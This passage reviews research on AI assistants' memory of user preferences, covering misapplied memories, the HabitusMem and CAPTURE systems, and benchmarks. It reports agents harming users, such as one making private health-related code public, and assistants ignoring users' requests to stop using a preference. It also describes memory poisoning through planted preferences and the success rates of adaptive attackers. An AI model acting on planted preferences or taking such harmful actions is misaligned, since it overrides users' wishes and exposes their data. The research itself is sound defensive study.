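Better tracking would fix only part of this problem. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a list of the user's true preferences, Claude and DeepSeek models still scored only 51.2 and 52.7 out of 100. Like GPT-6 Astra, the agents didn't always use the preferences they knew, and they often picked whatever was popular or highly rated instead of what the user liked.

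### Preferences applied in the wrong place

An assistant can apply a user's current preference to a task it doesn't fit. Suppose a user likes to skim novels, and their assistant is about to merge a company's product catalogue with a tool that can check the data quickly or comprehensively. The user gives speed a high weight when reading for pleasure, and the assistant uses the same weight for a task where errors are expensive, so it chooses the quick check.

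Dabas and colleagues built 105 scenarios of this kind. In each, the agent has memories from the user's private life that reflect one of five traits, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. The tasks come from seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. For each task, the researchers listed the settings that matter for safety, security or quality. They then measured the share of these settings that were worse when an agent had the memories than when it had none.

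The eight models did worse in 38% to 83% of these settings when given memories that reflected a trait, but in only 5% to 12% when given neutral memories of similar length. The mere presence of memories therefore explains little of the effect.

These figures are a worst case. Dabas and colleagues had a language model rewrite each scenario up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible, and they stress that the results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Part of the effect came from shared vocabulary, as when a memory and a setting both contain the word "quick". When the researchers used memories of the same trait that shared no such words with the task, the effect was 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

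An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as having settings that could go wrong in the same way. In a follow-up test, the researchers induced the error in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, an agent made a private code project public even though health-privacy law covered it.

Three common memory systems had the same problem, partly because they often stored preferences without their context. They can then store a user's habit of skimming novels as a general instruction to be quick, and the agent can no longer detect that the instruction came from an irrelevant context.

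Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the 105 scenarios, where private life and work are easy to tell apart. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. Relevance can be indirect. For example, a memory that a user follows Peter Singer's ethics matters for planning meals because it suggests they are vegetarian.

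### Memory as a belief about the user

If losing the context causes errors, a memory system could store it with each preference. This is the idea behind HabitusMem, a system that Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in a paper of the same name. They treat the user's preferences as a latent variable z and memory as the assistant's belief b about it:

b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) × ∫ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(z_{t−1}) dz_{t−1}

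Here o_t is the latest observation, such as a statement, a choice or a request. The integral is the previous belief after blurring, so this is the standard update for hidden, changing weights, applied to everything the user might want.

HabitusMem uses a small language model to read the history and the current request and write a short list of beliefs in words, without calculating any of these probabilities. Each entry has a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and a status (active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at the user's request). If someone orders oat milk once, the entry can limit that choice to a single delivery. The assistant then answers from the list without seeing the history.

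Lu and colleagues tested this on 5,000 questions about simulated users, with two different models as the assistant.

| What the assistant sees | Accuracy with Qwen | Accuracy with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| HabitusMem's list | 53.7% | 48.4% |
| Best other compact memory | 48.9% | 43.8% |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% |

The full history gave better answers than HabitusMem but was about 62 times as long. On VitaBench 2.0, two assistants using HabitusMem succeeded in all four attempts at 13.1% and 12.8% of tasks, compared with 13.0% and 11.0% when they used the full history.

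Little of HabitusMem's gain on the questions seems to come from tracking change. When Lu and colleagues left out the training examples that teach the model to revise old beliefs, accuracy rose by 0.7 points with Qwen and fell by 1.1 with DeepSeek. Training without the evidence, scope and status fields lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 1.9 points. Hiding the current request from the model that writes the list reduced accuracy far more, to about 40% and 34%, so HabitusMem's main strength is picking out what matters for the question at hand.

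In a set of small tests where the list of preferences was correct, both assistants answered correctly in nine cases out of ten when a newer preference had replaced an old one. When the user had asked the assistant to stop using a preference, the list recorded this every time, but one assistant respected the request in only one case out of ten and the other in two. Writing "do not use" next to a preference still shows the assistant that preference, which may be part of the problem.

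### Passing remarks and planted preferences

An assistant can mistake other things for a change in preference. Suppose it has learned that a user likes detailed technical explanations, and in week six it reads that they now want short summaries with no code. The user's preference may have changed because they moved into management. But they may want short answers only in quick meetings and still want detail in design reviews, or they may have been sarcastic after a long reply. The sentence may also come from a document that somebody else wrote. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) uses this example to show that one sentence isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

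Role-play causes similar confusion. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a middle-aged professional who once played a student in a story and later asks for help with a CV, which shouldn't include the student's details. GPT-4.1 mini kept fiction and fact apart in 26.0% of such tests. Adding any of seven memory systems lowered its score, to 22.4% at best, so storing more about a user doesn't solve the problem. The result also depends heavily on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.6% without a memory system.

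Two simple rules are common. An assistant can trust whatever is most recent, or it can trust only what comes from the user directly. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that relies only on these two features, meaning the claim's source and the time since the assistant last had support for the belief it contradicts:

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

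δ measures how different genuine and planted claims look when the rule uses only those two features. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proof uses the fact that the rule's acceptance rates for the two kinds of claim can't differ by more than δ. If δ is 0.3, a rule that accepts 90% of genuine claims must accept at least 60% of planted ones. The same reasoning applies to jokes and other passing remarks.

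On 480 matched pairs of simulated conversations, Hossain and colleagues estimated δ at 0.34, which means that the rate of accepting planted claims and the rate of rejecting genuine changes must add up to at least 66%. A filter that trusted only the user's own messages accepted 21% of the planted claims and rejected 46% of the genuine changes, for a total of 67%. Better tuning could therefore trade one kind of error for the other but could barely reduce the total.

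More information could lower the total. A separate classifier that used the whole history distinguished genuine from planted claims well enough to show that a total of 39% or less is achievable against the same attacker. The history shows, for example, whether the user has changed their mind about this before or whether anything else supports the new claim.

### Layers that fade at different rates

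CAPTURE, the system that Hossain and colleagues built, uses the history in this way. It sorts beliefs about the user into three layers, and its confidence in each belief fades with time since the last supporting evidence:

confidence = c × e^(−γ × days)

The factor c combines the initial confidence with a learned adjustment. The designers set the decay rate γ separately for each layer.

| Layer | Example | γ per day | Half-life | Left after nine days |
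|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | The user's profession | 0.01 | 69 days | 91% |
| Contextual | Habits for one project | 0.1 | 7 days | 41% |
| Transient | A goal for today | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 1% |

NS-DPO also discounts older evidence exponentially, but it applies the same rate to all of it. Giving each layer its own rate lets the assistant forget today's goal without forgetting the user's profession. When Hossain and colleagues let the system learn the three rates, all three moved towards 0.08, and the share of genuine preference changes it followed fell by 3.1 percentage points. The distinction between the layers therefore came from the designers rather than the training data.

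When a new claim arrives, a trained network chooses among six actions. For the sentence about short summaries, they might apply as follows.

| Action | When it would make sense |
|---|---|
| Keep the old belief | The user was being sarcastic |
| Add a new belief | The assistant had no view on the length of summaries |
| Narrow the old belief | The user wants detail only in design reviews |
| Revise the old belief | The user has moved into management |
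| Quarantine the claim | It came from a document, and nothing else supports it |
| Ask the user | Several of these remain plausible |

A quarantined claim can't affect any answer, and CAPTURE drops it after 14 days if nothing else supports it. CAPTURE replaces a belief in the stable layer only after the user makes at least two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session.

### Does CAPTURE make fewer mistakes?

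Hossain and colleagues compared CAPTURE with other designs on 480 simulated conversations that were not in any system's training data. The passing remarks in these conversations include sarcasm, typos and weak hints.

| Method | Genuine updates followed | Passing remarks stored | Planted preferences that affected an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recent text | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Replace whatever a new claim contradicts | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
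| Trust only the user's messages | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Standard network with the same training labels | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

CAPTURE beats the source filter on all three measures. It also avoids most of the false updates made by the method that trusts recent text, while following almost as many genuine changes as that method does. Much of the improvement comes from training on labelled examples of genuine and false changes, since a standard network trained on the same labels achieves most of it. The layers help most when two preferences are valid in different settings. There, CAPTURE narrowed the old belief 71% of the time, compared with 4% for the method that replaces whatever a new claim contradicts.

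CAPTURE resists planted preferences less well than the table suggests. An attacker who knew how the system worked and adapted to it succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE, up from 11.5%, and 22.1% of the time against the source filter, up from 20.0%. The difference between 24.7% and 22.1% is small enough to be chance. Twelve outside testers who knew nothing about the system succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the source filter. An assistant that reads many untrusted documents may therefore be no safer from a determined attacker with CAPTURE than with a simple filter, although it will follow more of its user's real changes in preference.

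### When is it worth asking?

A question gives the assistant new information, so it can do better than any rule that has to decide from existing evidence. Hossain and colleagues show that asking is worthwhile if

cost of asking + chance of a misleading answer < chance of being wrong without asking

If asking the user a question is as bad as a 9% chance of error, and 8% of answers are misleading, the assistant should ask whenever it would otherwise be wrong more than 17% of the time. Hossain and colleagues measured values close to these, but they present the numbers only as an illustration because they measured the burden of asking and the errors on different scales. The formula also assumes that an attacker can't tamper with the answer.

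CAPTURE asks the user a question when its uncertainty is about equal to an even choice among three or four actions. The designers set this threshold to allow at most one question every twelve turns. In the simulated conversations, 79% of its questions were warranted, and it asked in 70% of the cases that called for a question. Asking helps, but only to a limited extent. When the method that replaces contradicted beliefs was allowed to ask equally often, its rate of planted preferences fell from 34.8% to 30.5%.

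Most agents are poor at recognising when they need to ask. VitaBench 2.0 includes tasks that an agent can complete only by first asking the user or looking something up. Claude models averaged 27.4 out of 100 on these, compared with 46.0 on tasks that depended only on known preferences. Chen and colleagues found similar gaps for the other model families and report that agents often went ahead without the missing information.

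Questions would be especially useful after a life event. An assistant that hears about a promotion has some reason to think its user's preferences have changed, but not enough to act on. It could ask, "Would you like shorter answers now?" The question takes little effort to answer and could show whether they have. HorizonBench doesn't allow questions, so its scores may understate what an assistant could achieve in conversation.

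### Adapting or resisting change

The limit that Hossain and colleagues proved explains why quick and cautious assistants fail in opposite ways. It also explains why the trade-off between speed and caution eases whenever the assistant can tell the cases apart, whether from the history, the scope of a preference or the user's answer to a question.

How cautious an assistant should be about updating preferences depends on how often it sees genuine changes relative to passing remarks. Compared with trusting recent text, CAPTURE misses about 2 more of every hundred genuine changes but stores about 32 fewer of every hundred passing remarks. If both errors are equally bad, CAPTURE is the better choice unless genuine changes outnumber passing remarks by more than about 15 to one. Planted preferences are probably too rare in ordinary use to change this comparison much, but a single one could do more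 damage than many missed updates.

Mistakes about a user's preferences are rarely equally harmful. An assistant that wrongly starts writing shorter emails causes a minor annoyance that the user can correct, while one that wrongly makes private code public may do permanent harm. This favours adapting quickly on matters of style and requiring more evidence before risky actions. CAPTURE partly follows this approach by keeping its safety threshold outside the memory, so stored preferences can't change it. Without that threshold, it followed 87.5% of genuine updates instead of 83.5%, but its rate of safety failures tripled.

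No single test covers both problems well. HorizonBench contains no planted preferences, so it can't measure how often an assistant accepts preferences from the wrong source. When Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on it, CAPTURE was no more accurate at belief revision than the method that favours recent text (0.78 against 0.79), though it was better at resolving contradictions (0.72 against 0.58). Favouring recent text also beat reading the full history in their test, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite for every model they tried. The two groups used different measures and models, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

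### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users make these experiments possible, because nobody can look up when a real person's preference changed. But the designer decides how often preferences change, why, and what counts as the right response. In HorizonBench, 59% of the questions concern changed preferences, far more than we would expect for a typical life event based on the human ratings. CAPTURE's test contains 192 attempts to plant a preference and 132 genuine changes. An assistant tuned to either mix could be too quick to accept that a real person's preference has changed, or too suspicious of the change.

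Simulated users' preferences may also be too easy to infer. Xiao and colleagues argue that conversations written by language models are more alike and more explicit than real ones. They built a test from 2,500 real chatbot conversations and had people check what each one revealed about the user. GPT-4.1 mini picked up 55% of what users stated directly and less than 1% of what they only implied. DeepSeek V3.2 picked up 54% and 47%, so the gap is smaller for stronger models. Even in this test, a language model wrote the later conversations in which users' information changes.

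In the closest thing to a test on real changes, 40 people used an assistant for two to three weeks and labelled the preferences it had picked up as genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or wrong. Hossain and colleagues then replayed these conversations to each system. Judges preferred CAPTURE's answers to those of an assistant without memory 67.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the method that replaces contradicted beliefs, but the margins of error overlap. The researchers added the planted preferences themselves, and whenever CAPTURE asked a question, it received a perfectly accurate answer taken from the participant's stored labels.

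In all of these studies, the user's preferences change independently of the system being tested. The simulated users follow a script, and the 40 participants talked to a neutral assistant with no memory. The tests measure only whether an assistant tracks changes in preferences, so one that changes what its users want could still score perfectly.
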